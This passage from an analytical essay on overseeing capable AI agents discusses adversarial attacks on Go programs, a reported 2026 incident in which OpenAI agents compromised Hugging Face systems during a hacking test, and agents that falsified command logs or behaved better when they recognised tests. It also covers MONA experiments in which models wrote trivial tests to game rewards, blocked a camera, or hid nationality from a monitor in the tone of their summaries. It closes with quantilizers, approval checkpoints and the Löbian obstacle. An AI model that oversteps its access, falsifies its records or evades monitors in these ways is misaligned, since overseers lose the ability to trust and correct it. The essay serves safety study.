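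The adversary scores 97 per cent against KataGo but plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Elo ratings can't describe this combination of results. A 97 per cent score corresponds to a lead of about 600 points, so if KataGo were 2,000 points ahead of some amateur, the adversary should be 2,600 ahead of him and lose about one game in three million. In fact, the amateur would probably win. Knowing which player is stronger is therefore not enough to predict who will win, even in a game with fixed rules and a known objective.

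KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the retrained program and two further defences. In the first, a KataGo program and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the second, the researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the network's design.

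Newly trained adversaries beat each defence. The program trained against the attack never lost to the original adversary, but further training raised that adversary's win rate from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence. Changing the network didn't help either. *Adversarial policies in Go* adds that the same kind of attack works on several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

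A natural response is to have KataGo search more before each move. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines per move, and 64 visits are enough to make the December 2023 version superhuman. The table shows how adversaries fared as search increased. The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by Tseng and colleagues.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
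|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| December 2023, trained on the attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on the attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024, trained on newer attacks too | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |

Longer search and training against the attacks both make them harder. Yet an adversary won more than half its games against the May 2024 version, even when that version used about a thousand times the search needed for superhuman play. A separate adversary exploited a different weakness, in which the December 2023 version gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues expect that a robust Go program will need significant changes in design, though they don't claim that one is impossible.

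An attack that beats KataGo 97 per cent of the time need not change a spectator's estimate that KataGo has a 99.9 per cent chance against an ordinary opponent. But if one opponent in ten knows the attack, KataGo's overall chance falls to about 90 per cent, and against someone who has prepared the attack, its chance is 3 per cent. The spectator cannot work out which of these situations he is in from a thousand past victories over people who had never heard of the attack.

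Secrecy gives the commander some protection, because the adversary needed a copy of KataGo to practise on. But the attack also worked on programs the adversary had never played, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer. She may gain more from the fact that, according to Tseng and colleagues, people can easily teach novices to defend against the ring attack. Someone who could never predict KataGo's best moves could therefore have warned against some of its worst mistakes.

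### From the test to the job

OpenAI's agents behaved very differently in different setups. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the public ChatGPT service's instructions and supporting software, which the test that led to the break-in had not used.

In this case the public version was safer than the tested one, but an overseer could also test the safer version and then rely on the result for the less safe one. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs in its public version and once in 100 without the added protections. If she runs the public version 1,000 times, she has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If a colleague then uses the model without the protections for 1,000 runs of internal research, he should expect about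 ten cases.

Good evidence about one setting can also fail to cover another. METR was somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and because OpenAI extensively monitored its models' internal use, which had brought incidents to light. OpenAI monitored many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but the monitors were not running on the hacking tests in July.

Changed conditions would be a problem even if agents did not notice them, but METR also observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. If a model can recognise tests and behaves better in them, its test record will make it look more reliable than it is. If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, an overseer can ordinarily be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below 1 per cent. But if the model recognises nine in ten of those tests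 and always behaves well in them, only the other 30 or so are informative, and the overseer can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 10 per cent.

The 2026 evidence does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol hid bad behaviour in this way. The agents in the Hugging Face attack thought a great deal about how OpenAI would score them, which OpenAI calls metagaming, and this made them behave worse. They also guessed wrongly about the scorer. The evidence does show that models already reason about tests and act on their conclusions, so good behaviour in a test is becoming harder to interpret. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It also says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't settle the matter.

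Testers can reduce the problem by using the same instructions, tools and protections as the real job, and by drawing test cases from it. They can also keep checking after release, when every case is real, so an agent can't gain by behaving well only in tests. But the first serious failure may then happen during real work.

### Putting the means into the specification

Much of this trouble comes from specifying only the result, and the main response is to specify the course of action as well. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does this in its definition of "reliable capability", which requires an agent to complete the task through actions that all stay within stated constraints. The constraints cover whose authority the agent is using, which tools and data it may use, how much it may spend, which steps need a person's approval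 and what evidence it must leave behind.

The definition can be written in the notation of outcome-level guarantees. An agent is capable in environment e if some sequence of actions a gives a result with the property φ:

there is an a such that φ(r(e, a)) is true

To be reliably capable, the sequence it actually takes must meet a second condition as well:

φ(r(e, a)) is true, and for every step t, c(hₜ, aₜ) is true

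Here aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything relevant that happened before it, and c is the test each action must pass. Capability requires that a successful path exists, while reliability requires every action on the chosen path to pass the test. The test depends on the history because an action may be acceptable only with prior approval.

Tripathi and colleagues give the example of an agent that audits a company's invoices. The agent's report might be entirely accurate even though it read invoices that the person who requested the audit had no right to see. The agent would still meet a specification that covers only the report, but a check on each request for data would block it from reading those invoices. The overseer doesn't have to predict which invoices the agent will ask for.

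They also require that restrictions never loosen when one agent calls on another. If the first agent may read invoices and query the accounts, and the second may query the accounts and send email, the second may only query the accounts while it works for the first. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated in July to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first treated as authorisation. A rule like this would have mattered there, because under it no agent can grant a permission that it doesn't hold.

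If the overseer checks each step directly, it no longer has to assume that means matter only through results. These checks also help when harm would show too late, because the system can refuse an action before it does damage, and when tests are unrepresentative, because the checks continue while the agent is in use. Checking steps does not help in KataGo's case, because its losing moves were all legal.

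Tripathi and colleagues report that the system intervened on 94.8 per cent of actions that broke the rules, while the agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. That intervention rate may be adequate against occasional mistakes, but it offers less protection against a persistent agent. If each attempt had an independent 5.2 per cent chance of getting through, an agent that made 13 attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

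### Who lists the forbidden means

A constraint on how an agent acts needs to be checked as much as a constraint on the result does. In OpenAI's hacking test, the instructions named the one weakness that each agent could use, and the agents discussed this limit at length. But the scorer never checked whether they kept to it, so an agent could succeed without doing so.

The verifier also needs a record that the agent can't alter. The agents expected someone to check their methods, so they looked for ways to falsify the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined contained at least one false entry, in which the command shown was not the one the agent had run. All the falsifications they saw were small experiments, but more extensive ones would have been harder to detect.

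OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and reward it for stopping when a task is impossible. This addresses one cause of the incident, since an agent that can stop without penalty has less reason to cheat. Such graders could also teach a model to make its conduct look good. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training models on whether their written reasoning looks acceptable, because this reduces the pressure on models to conceal their intentions.

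Somebody still has to decide what the constraints are. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list every sequence of actions that an agent built to work flexibly might take. Tripathi and colleagues don't need such a list, because they apply the same tests to every step of any sequence. But those tests can only cover what their writers thought to include.

A list of forbidden actions permits anything its writers failed to imagine. A list of permitted tools is safer, but an agent may find a new use for one of them. OpenAI's agents exchanged their messages through an internal service they had permission to use for something else. An overseer could instead forbid the effect, with a rule such as "no contact with other agents by any route". This covers routes she has never thought of, but her verifier then has to detect contact through them.

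## Restricting an agent to steps its overseer can foresee

An overseer could confine the agent to steps that she can foresee, or can at least understand when she sees them, instead of listing forbidden actions or effects. This will usually make the agent somewhat less capable, because the best step is sometimes one she would never have considered. She would choose the more predictable of two equally capable agents, but when a restriction reduces capability, she has to weigh how much performance is lost against the kind of foresight she gains.

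### Expected motion and revealing motion

A robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. Someone who knows which cup it is going for expects a straight reach. Someone who doesn't know can't tell from the start of a straight reach where the arm is heading. If the arm swings out to the right, she soon realises that it is going for the right-hand cup, but a person who already knew the goal would not have expected the detour. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call the straight reach predictable and the detour legible. In terms of conditional probabilities:

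predictable: P(motion | goal) is high

legible: P(goal | start of the motion) is high

Bayes' rule connects the two. Suppose an observer thinks that an arm reaching for the right-hand cup will start straight with probability 0.8, swing right with probability 0.18 and swing left with probability 0.02, and that the last two probabilities are swapped for the left-hand cup. If she initially considers both cups equally likely, a straight start leaves each at 50 per cent, while a swing to the right makes her 90 per cent sure of the right-hand cup. For someone who already knows the arm is reaching for the right-hand cup, the straight start carries 0.3 bits of surprise and the swing to the right carries 2.5 bits.

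*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) compared exaggerated and direct motion with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human. Viewers were scored on how quickly and correctly they named the goal. The average score was 6.75 for exaggerated motion and 5.73 for direct motion, and random guessing would have scored 2.5. People who knew the goal rated the direct motion 0.8 points closer to what they had expected, on a seven-point scale.

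HERB was the exception, because its direct reach was no more expected than its detour. The researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and each imagined a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. A designer who wants a machine to be predictable therefore has to know what its particular overseer expects of it.

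Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, found that exaggerating a robot's motion helped observers only while the motion stayed fairly close to what they expected. Beyond that, observers became less confident that they knew the robot's intention.

Predictable conduct is more useful to an overseer who is sure of an agent's goal, because any departure from what she expects is a warning. If she is unsure of the goal, she gains more from legible conduct, which helps her infer it. But she can compare only the goals she has thought of, and an agent with some other goal could behave as if it were pursuing one of those.

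### Rewarding steps instead of results

Developers can also favour understandable steps during training by using process-based training, which rewards each step, instead of outcome-based training, which rewards the result. The difference matters when a bad step leads to a good result. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. Rewarding his steps instead of his answer would avoid encouraging him to use that method again.

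Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each step, using primary-school word problems. Both produced similar numbers of wrong answers, but getting the reasoning right as well required feedback on the steps or a learned model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct answers, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning to 3.4 per cent, from 14.0 per cent for the previous best. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. A model trained on those judgements picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2 per cent of problems, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model trained only on final answers.

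Attention to steps therefore improved performance in mathematics. But mathematics is a favourable case, because a competent reader can check that a line of algebra follows without knowing where the solution is going. To judge a queen sacrifice in chess, she would need to know what it leads to.

Rewarding individual steps also does not restrict an agent to steps that people understand. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to maximise the total of its rewards, so it can still learn a step that looks good to the overseer and also sets up a later reward by means she would reject.

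### Training each step on its own

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the incentive for such preparation. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In situation s, the two kinds of training favour different actions a:

ordinary training: the a that maximises r(s, a) + expected later rewards

MONA: the a that maximises r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward. Approval is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what followed. The agent can still learn long plans, but only from her foresight, not by discovering which actions lead to good results.

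In the first of three tests, a language model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for a solution, and then wrote code to pass them. A grader scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. If the task is to recognise isosceles triangles, for example, a program that always answers "true" passes ten tests that all have the answer "true". Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the experimenters had held back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both models received the same rewards for the same work, and differed only in whether the reward for the code could influence how the model learned to write tests.

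The second test asked a model to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The experimenters had set up the data so that the "correct" decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and with nationality every time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored above 0.4, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries, because it had encoded the information in their tone. For example, the summary for a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 praised her low ratio of debt to income, while the summary for an otherwise identical English woman warned that she had very little left to spend. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality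 didn't affect its decisions.

In the third test, an agent on a small grid earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, which was meant to limit the agent to one point. Agents trained to look far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from a neural-network version of this test. The first two rows below come from results that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the third comes from Heath's small pilot, in which a learned model replaced an ideal overseer.

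| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The agent in the last row was safe mainly because it rarely achieved anything. Heath attributes its poor performance to too little training. This is plausible, since it trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the original. But the pilot can't show whether the agent would have learned the task or the trick with more training.

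### What MONA gives up

In these tests, the agent lost only reward that nobody wanted it to have. In the loan test, the model lost as much as 0.6 points per decision, all of it from discrimination. The tests focus on bad strategies that the overseer misses, so they can't measure how many good strategies she would also miss.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the loss in capability depends on the overseer's foresight. If her approval accurately reflects how well she would do after each possible action, the trained agent will do at least as well as she would. It may do better, because it can consider actions that would not have occurred to her. If her approval reflects optimal behavior after each action, the agent will behave optimally too. MONA excludes actions whose value depends on a continuation that she can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult,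 if not impossible, to achieve with MONA. They recommend it for future systems whose strategies people could not evaluate, not for present ones, where they think monitoring is usually enough.

An overseer might try to recover the lost performance by basing her approval on the results of each step. In a variant of the loan test, a fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the summary's approval depended on how that decision scored. The tone of the summaries soon revealed the applicant's nationality again. Approval has to reflect whether the plan seems good to the overseer, and the more she relies on results, the closer she comes to ordinary training.

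MONA also doesn't prevent bad behavior that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, the model could have written code that stored the expected answer to each test instead of computing it. The designer therefore has to make each step small enough for someone to judge, which becomes harder as agents learn to do more in one step.

The overseer may not be able to predict the agent's next action, but the training favours actions whose usefulness she can recognise when she sees them.

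### Choosing among trusted actions

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) chooses from a distribution of actions that the overseer already trusts, such as what people do in the same job, so the overseer doesn't have to judge each step. The agent ranks those actions by how useful it expects them to be, keeps the top fraction q of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1% of those actions. This is meant to reduce the risk that the agent chooses an action that scored well only because of a flaw in the score, which might happen if it always took the highest-scoring action.

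If people take a disastrous action one time in a million, the worst case is that the agent ranks every disastrous action in its top hundredth. They then make up 0.000001 / 0.01 of that fraction, or one in ten thousand. In general,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

This holds for harms that nobody has thought of, because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. For the same reason, an overseer who forecasts the agent's actions from that distribution will, on average, be at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, more surprised than if she knew the agent's true probabilities.

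This restriction also limits rare good actions. AlphaGo estimated a one-in-10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. At that probability, a quantilizer based on human moves with q = 0.01 would play it at most one time in a hundred. With q = 0.0001 it could play the move every time, but the bound on the probability of disaster would rise from one in ten thousand to one in a hundred.

The bound also depends on the one-in-a-million figure, which is hard to establish. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take three million trials without a disaster. The trials must resemble the situation the agent now faces, and an action must do no more harm when the agent takes it than when a person does. For example, a clerk may telephone the recipient before making a large payment, and an agent that copies the payment without the call takes a different risk. Farquhar and colleagues add that choosing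 the right fraction and the right distribution is difficult.

The protection weakens quickly over many steps. Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, and people take each one time in a hundred. People will cause the disaster by chance one time in a million. If the agent ranks each of those actions first and applies q = 0.01 at every step, it will take all three every time. A designer can prevent this by having the agent choose once among whole plans, so the factor of 100 applies only once. But the designer then needs a trusted distribution of whole plans, and the best hundredth of those may be little better than what people already do.

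Developers commonly use a looser version of the same idea, in which they penalise a model for moving away from its starting policy. Farquhar and colleagues object that this distance is not directly related to how dangerous the new policy is or how hard it is to supervise. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that most methods of limiting optimisation had not been tested in frontier systems, with the notable exception of approval-based training like MONA's.

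### Playing like a person

Chess gives an idea of how much strength an agent can lose by acting as people do. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, trained nine programs called Maia on games between amateurs. Each program learned from players of roughly one strength, and the nine levels ranged from about 1100 to 1900 on the Lichess website's rating scale. Without searching ahead, each plays the move it predicts a player at its level would most likely make.

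Maia matched the moves of players at its level about half the time. Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human, matched them about four times in ten at best. A club player who predicts each program's move by choosing his own would therefore be right perhaps ten more times in a hundred with Maia than with Stockfish. To get that gain, he has to use a program well over 1,000 rating points weaker, and a gap of 1,000 points gives the weaker side an expected score of about 0.3 per cent.

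This trade-off is bad for a player who wants to win, but good for one who wants a realistic sparring partner. Imitation removes strong moves that the player would have understood as soon as they saw them, and it keeps human blunders because they are typical. MONA would allow those strong moves and discourage the blunders, provided the overseer could tell them apart.

### Asking a person to approve each step

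An overseer can also leave the agent's policy alone and insist on approving its actions. She then has to judge each step before it happens, but doesn't have to predict it. However, an agent that acts every ten seconds sends her 360 requests an hour. If she spends five seconds on each, she works for half of every hour and understands very little. If the agent asks only about the one action in twenty that would be hard to undo, she can spend 100 seconds on each request in the same half hour. With ten such agents, she has only ten seconds for each request.

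In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene as one failure of systems with many agents. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn that constant requests can produce habituation, fatigue and superficial consent. They did not measure this, but it fits the older finding that long use of automation weakens attention. They would place checkpoints before actions that are consequential, are hard to reverse or affect people other than the user, and when uncertainty is high.

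Few published descriptions of agents explain where those checkpoints are. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 research papers, technical documents and similar sources. Forty clearly described how the system controlled the agent's use of tools, and 37 described records of what the agent did. Only six made clear where a person or rule could stop an action, and only four made clear whether the checker was independent of the agent. Shi and DiFranzo chose detailed sources, so ordinary documentation may be worse. But developers may have checkpoints they don't describe publicly.

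Even a well-placed checkpoint achieves little if the person can't assess the request. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, points out that several coding agents ask people to approve commands whose consequences they can't realistically judge in the time available. An explanation from the agent may make matters worse. In a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, cited by Lumbroso, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right. In later work with language models, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency.

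Approving a whole plan in advance takes less attention than approving every step, and the overseer can review it without hurrying. But when conditions are uncertain, the plan has to leave some choices open. A plan such as "find the fault and repair it" covers almost anything the agent might do to the software. The overseer can require the agent to return for approval whenever it departs from the plan, but it will have to return more often if the plan is more precise.

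### Written reasoning as advance notice

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which lets monitors like OpenAI's stop an action in time. If a model writes that a test checks only one value and that it will therefore hard-code that value, the overseer can predict the model's next step, which she could not have done on her own. Relying on this reasoning does not reduce the model's capability, as long as the model would reason this way anyway.

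The notice is useful only if the text contains what the action depends on, in a form its reader can follow. The loan summaries did not meet this condition. They looked like ordinary financial analysis, and the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 out of a possible 1, yet the decisions depended on nationality. Farquhar and colleagues discovered this by changing the nationality on each application and seeing how the decisions changed.

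Lumbroso proposes a similar test for any record of an agent's reasons, which is whether a second reader can use it to predict what the agent would do in different circumstances. An agent might report that it settled a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one, "because the older one still referenced the removed endpoint". A reader can infer that the agent would have kept the older version if the endpoint, an address that other programs use, still existed. She can then restore the endpoint and run the agent again to check. If the agent still keeps the newer version, the stated reason was not the deciding one. She could not run this test if the agent had reported only that it kept the newer version.

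Legible reasoning can conflict with capability because training usually rewards results, and a model may get better results with reasoning that people can't follow. The monitor in the loan test probably didn't teach the model to conceal nationality. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty, so that the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in the tone of its summaries. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality, and that the reward for correct decisions was enough to make it convey the information covertly.

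OpenAI said in September 2026 that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, had declined. An overseer can respond by blocking any action whose reasoning she can't follow, but this may severely disrupt long tasks. If she can't follow the reasoning for 5 per cent of an agent's actions, and these occur independently, a 50-action task has about an 8 per cent chance of finishing without an interruption.

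## Approving an agent's design without knowing its actions

If an overseer would lose too much by stopping an agent whenever its reasoning becomes hard to follow, she can try to judge how the agent chooses instead of what it will choose. Yudkowsky explains that Deep Blue's programmers did this when they concluded, from how the program searched through possible sequences of moves, that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively toward that goal.

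This kind of judgement is called Vingean reflection. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, define it as trusting that a future self will apply its intelligence to our goals, even though we cannot predict exactly what it will do. They compare it to planning a drive through an unfamiliar city, where you choose the route beforehand and leave the details to your future self. The same problem arises when we trust a separate agent.

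According to Vinge's Principle, anyone who builds or authorises an agent more capable than herself must judge its design rather than approve its actions one by one, because she can't work out what those actions will be. The standard theory of rational choice avoids this difficulty by assuming an ideal reasoner, which could calculate today what its improved successor would do in every situation. But such a reasoner would gain nothing from the improvement. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, therefore favours models in which an agent reasons about its successor abstractly. It treats formal proof as the best such model available, but doubts that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

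### An agent that acts only on proof

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which may approve others in turn. In the paper's model, an agent acts only when it has proved that the action achieves its goal.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give the agent a fallback action, such as doing nothing. Suppose it controls the floodgates of a reservoir, and its fallback is to leave them alone. A clever but untrusted component, the suggester, proposes an action together with a proof that

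expected utility of the action ≥ expected utility of the fallback

An action is defined as safe if this inequality holds. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it leaves the gates alone. However good or bad the suggester is, the agent will do at least as well as its fallback, provided that everything its axioms prove is true.

Now the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor that has a better suggester and the same kind of verifier. The agent must prove that this is safe too, but it can't foresee what the successor will do with the gates. It can try to argue about every action b at once:

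1. If the successor takes b, then b is either its fallback or an action it has proved safe.
2. If the successor can prove that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So whatever the successor does is at least as good as its fallback.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. It also needs to know that the successor's fallback is as good as its own, which is easy if both leave the gates alone. The second line is where it has to trust the successor's proofs. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that", the line is

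□ safe(b) → safe(b)

If the agent could predict that the successor would open gate 3, it could look for its own proof that opening gate 3 is safe, and would not need the second line.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a consistent set of axioms can supply the second line only for statements that the axioms already prove. If they prove □P → P, they also prove P. This restriction is surprising because the line looks harmless, especially if the successor uses the same axioms as the agent.

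The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Assume that the axioms prove □P → P, and reason from them as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable as well.
2. Anyone can check a proof, so it is also provable that L is provable.
3. Together, these make P provable.
4. By the assumption, P is then true.
5. So if L is provable, then P. That is what L states, so we have just proved L.
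6. Since L is provable, P follows.

Let P be "opening every gate at once is safe". If the agent's axioms include the principle "if these axioms prove P, then P is true", they prove P, and the agent may open every gate and flood the valley. If P is instead "0 = 1", the principle is equivalent to the statement that the axioms are consistent. Gödel had already shown that no consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove their own consistency.

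The agent's designers trusted its axioms when they approved it. The agent can't repeat their argument from those axioms alone, so it can't approve even an obviously harmless rewrite of itself that keeps the same axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

Similar trouble can arise without formal proofs, because the argument needs only a few rules about □ that many theories of knowledge and belief share. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics, which underlie most models of agency in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences. It offers two replacements that avoid this.

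### The button that nobody presses

An agent that trusts its successors too easily fails in the opposite way. Suppose its only goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when. If it does nothing now, it will face the same choice a moment later. Fallenstein and Soares describe how it might reason that at the next step it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. Either way, it concludes, the button gets pressed, so it needn't press it now. It reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox, and people risk something similar when each reviewer skims a document because another will read it afterwards.

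An agent that can't trust its own proofs has to press the button, because it can't show that waiting is safe. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as how ordinary axioms avoid the procrastination paradox, and they warn that solving one may bring back the other.

A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* objects that the bad reasoning works only if the chain of successors has no end. With a deadline of 100 steps, the hundredth agent has nobody to defer to, so it presses the button. A deadline is a good solution for tasks that finish, but an agent that keeps a reservoir safe indefinitely has no last step, and giving it one would limit how many successors it could approve.

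### Partial solutions

The simplest way around the obstacle works for only a limited number of rewrites. It starts with trusted axioms T₀. T₁ adds the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites the agent has only T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ raises the limit to a thousand rewrites. Each successor must also use weaker axioms than its predecessor, though it may be much better at finding proofs from them.

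In Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews*, a reviewer describes a working prototype of such a tower, which can reason about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs. The tower's depth depends on how strong an assumption about infinite sets the user accepts.

Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can prove that the next is correct about one kind of statement. These are statements that a condition a computer can check, such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world", holds at every time t. An agent whose only goal is to keep such a condition true could therefore approve successors forever. The button goal has a different form, because it requires the button to be pressed at *some* time. Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to goals in which later rewards count for less, provided a computer can calculate the rewards.

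Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if each theory in an endless sequence proves the next one sound (that is, proves that all the next one's theorems are true), then none of the theories is true of the ordinary whole numbers. They can hold only in structures with extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Roughly speaking, such a theory could prove that the button gets pressed at some time, even though that time never comes.

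*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor prove theorems but not act. The first agent keeps control of the floodgates and uses the successor as an assistant. This avoids the hardest part of the problem, but the first agent, which is less capable, then has to take every action itself, like a person who must approve each step.

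Another approach uses probabilistic reasoning, for which Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this observation and counts one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when it had the chance. The paper's first result is that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once has no reason to prefer a policy of modifying itself. But such an agent never has to trust a later decision, so the result does not address the question that Vinge's Principle raises.

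Their second agent makes each choice separately and is unsure about its other choices. Suppose it must press a green or a red button twice, and at the second press it can't remember the first. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it pressed red the first time, red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it may settle for $5 when it could have had $10. Demski and colleagues have to assume that the agent never settles for a worse outcome in this way, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable. They present their results as sketches and try to weaken the assumption. Using probabilities also doesn't guarantee that an agent avoids the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares mention an earlier probabilistic system that suffered from it in almost the same form.

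A more basic objection is to using proofs at all. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that a proof about the environment depends on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Fallenstein and Soares accept that logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect it to remain useful for source code. This defence is weaker for today's AI. The floodgate agent can learn from its successor's code that the successor acts only on proofs, but a neural network's code is short and mostly describes arithmetic. Its behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read in this way.

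### Intent instead of instructions

People have long given authority to others whose actions they couldn't foresee. The US Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) tells commanders to state the purpose of an operation and the result they want, and to let subordinates decide how to achieve it as far as the situation allows. Suppose a commander orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until dawn so that a supply column can cross. If the column crosses at a ford upstream instead, a lieutenant who understands the purpose will move to protect the ford, while an agent whose specification says only "hold the bridge" will stay at the bridge.

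Under the manual, this freedom depends on competence, shared understanding and mutual trust, which take time to build. The manual also advises commanders to control less closely when a situation is unpredictable and their unit is experienced. The Red Cross would instead confine autonomous weapons to predictable environments. Both positions can be right if the commander has much better grounds for trusting the lieutenant's judgement than for trusting the weapon.

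*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a way to command autonomous weapons that act too fast or too slowly for people to follow. The idea comes from medicine, where patients can state in advance what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. A commander would agree to an "advance control directive" before deployment. To prepare it, she would watch the system in simulation, with cyber defences slowed down and long undersea patrols sped up so that a person could follow them. The directive would specify what the system may do and who is responsible for it.

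Devitt treats trust between people and AI in military operations as a contract, which the commander can examine after an incident. A contract suits limits that the commander can write down, but the lieutenant is most valuable in situations the contract doesn't cover. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns.

### When neither the work nor the result can be checked

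In 1979 William Ouchi, who studied organisations, argued that the way a manager should control work depends on how well she understands how it is done and how well she can measure its results. She can supervise what people do if she understands the work, or judge the results if she can measure them. When she can do neither, as in a research laboratory, Ouchi thought she must rely on what he called clan control, which means choosing people carefully and bringing them to share the organisation's values.

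The AI cases below are illustrations, not Ouchi's.

| | Results easy to measure | Results hard to measure |
|---|---|---|
| **Work well understood** | Control either. A car brakes for a stopped lorry. | Control behaviour. An agent audits invoices, and a filter checks each request for data. |
| **Work poorly understood** | Control output. An agent writes an unfamiliar proof, and Lean checks it. | Rely on shared values. An agent plans research whose worth may not be clear for ten years. |

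As an agent becomes more capable than its overseer, she understands less of how it does its work. If she can check the results, as with formal proofs, she loses little by not understanding the work. If she can't, she has to rely on the agent's values, and approving the agent means approving its design.

### Whether trust between people is a good guide

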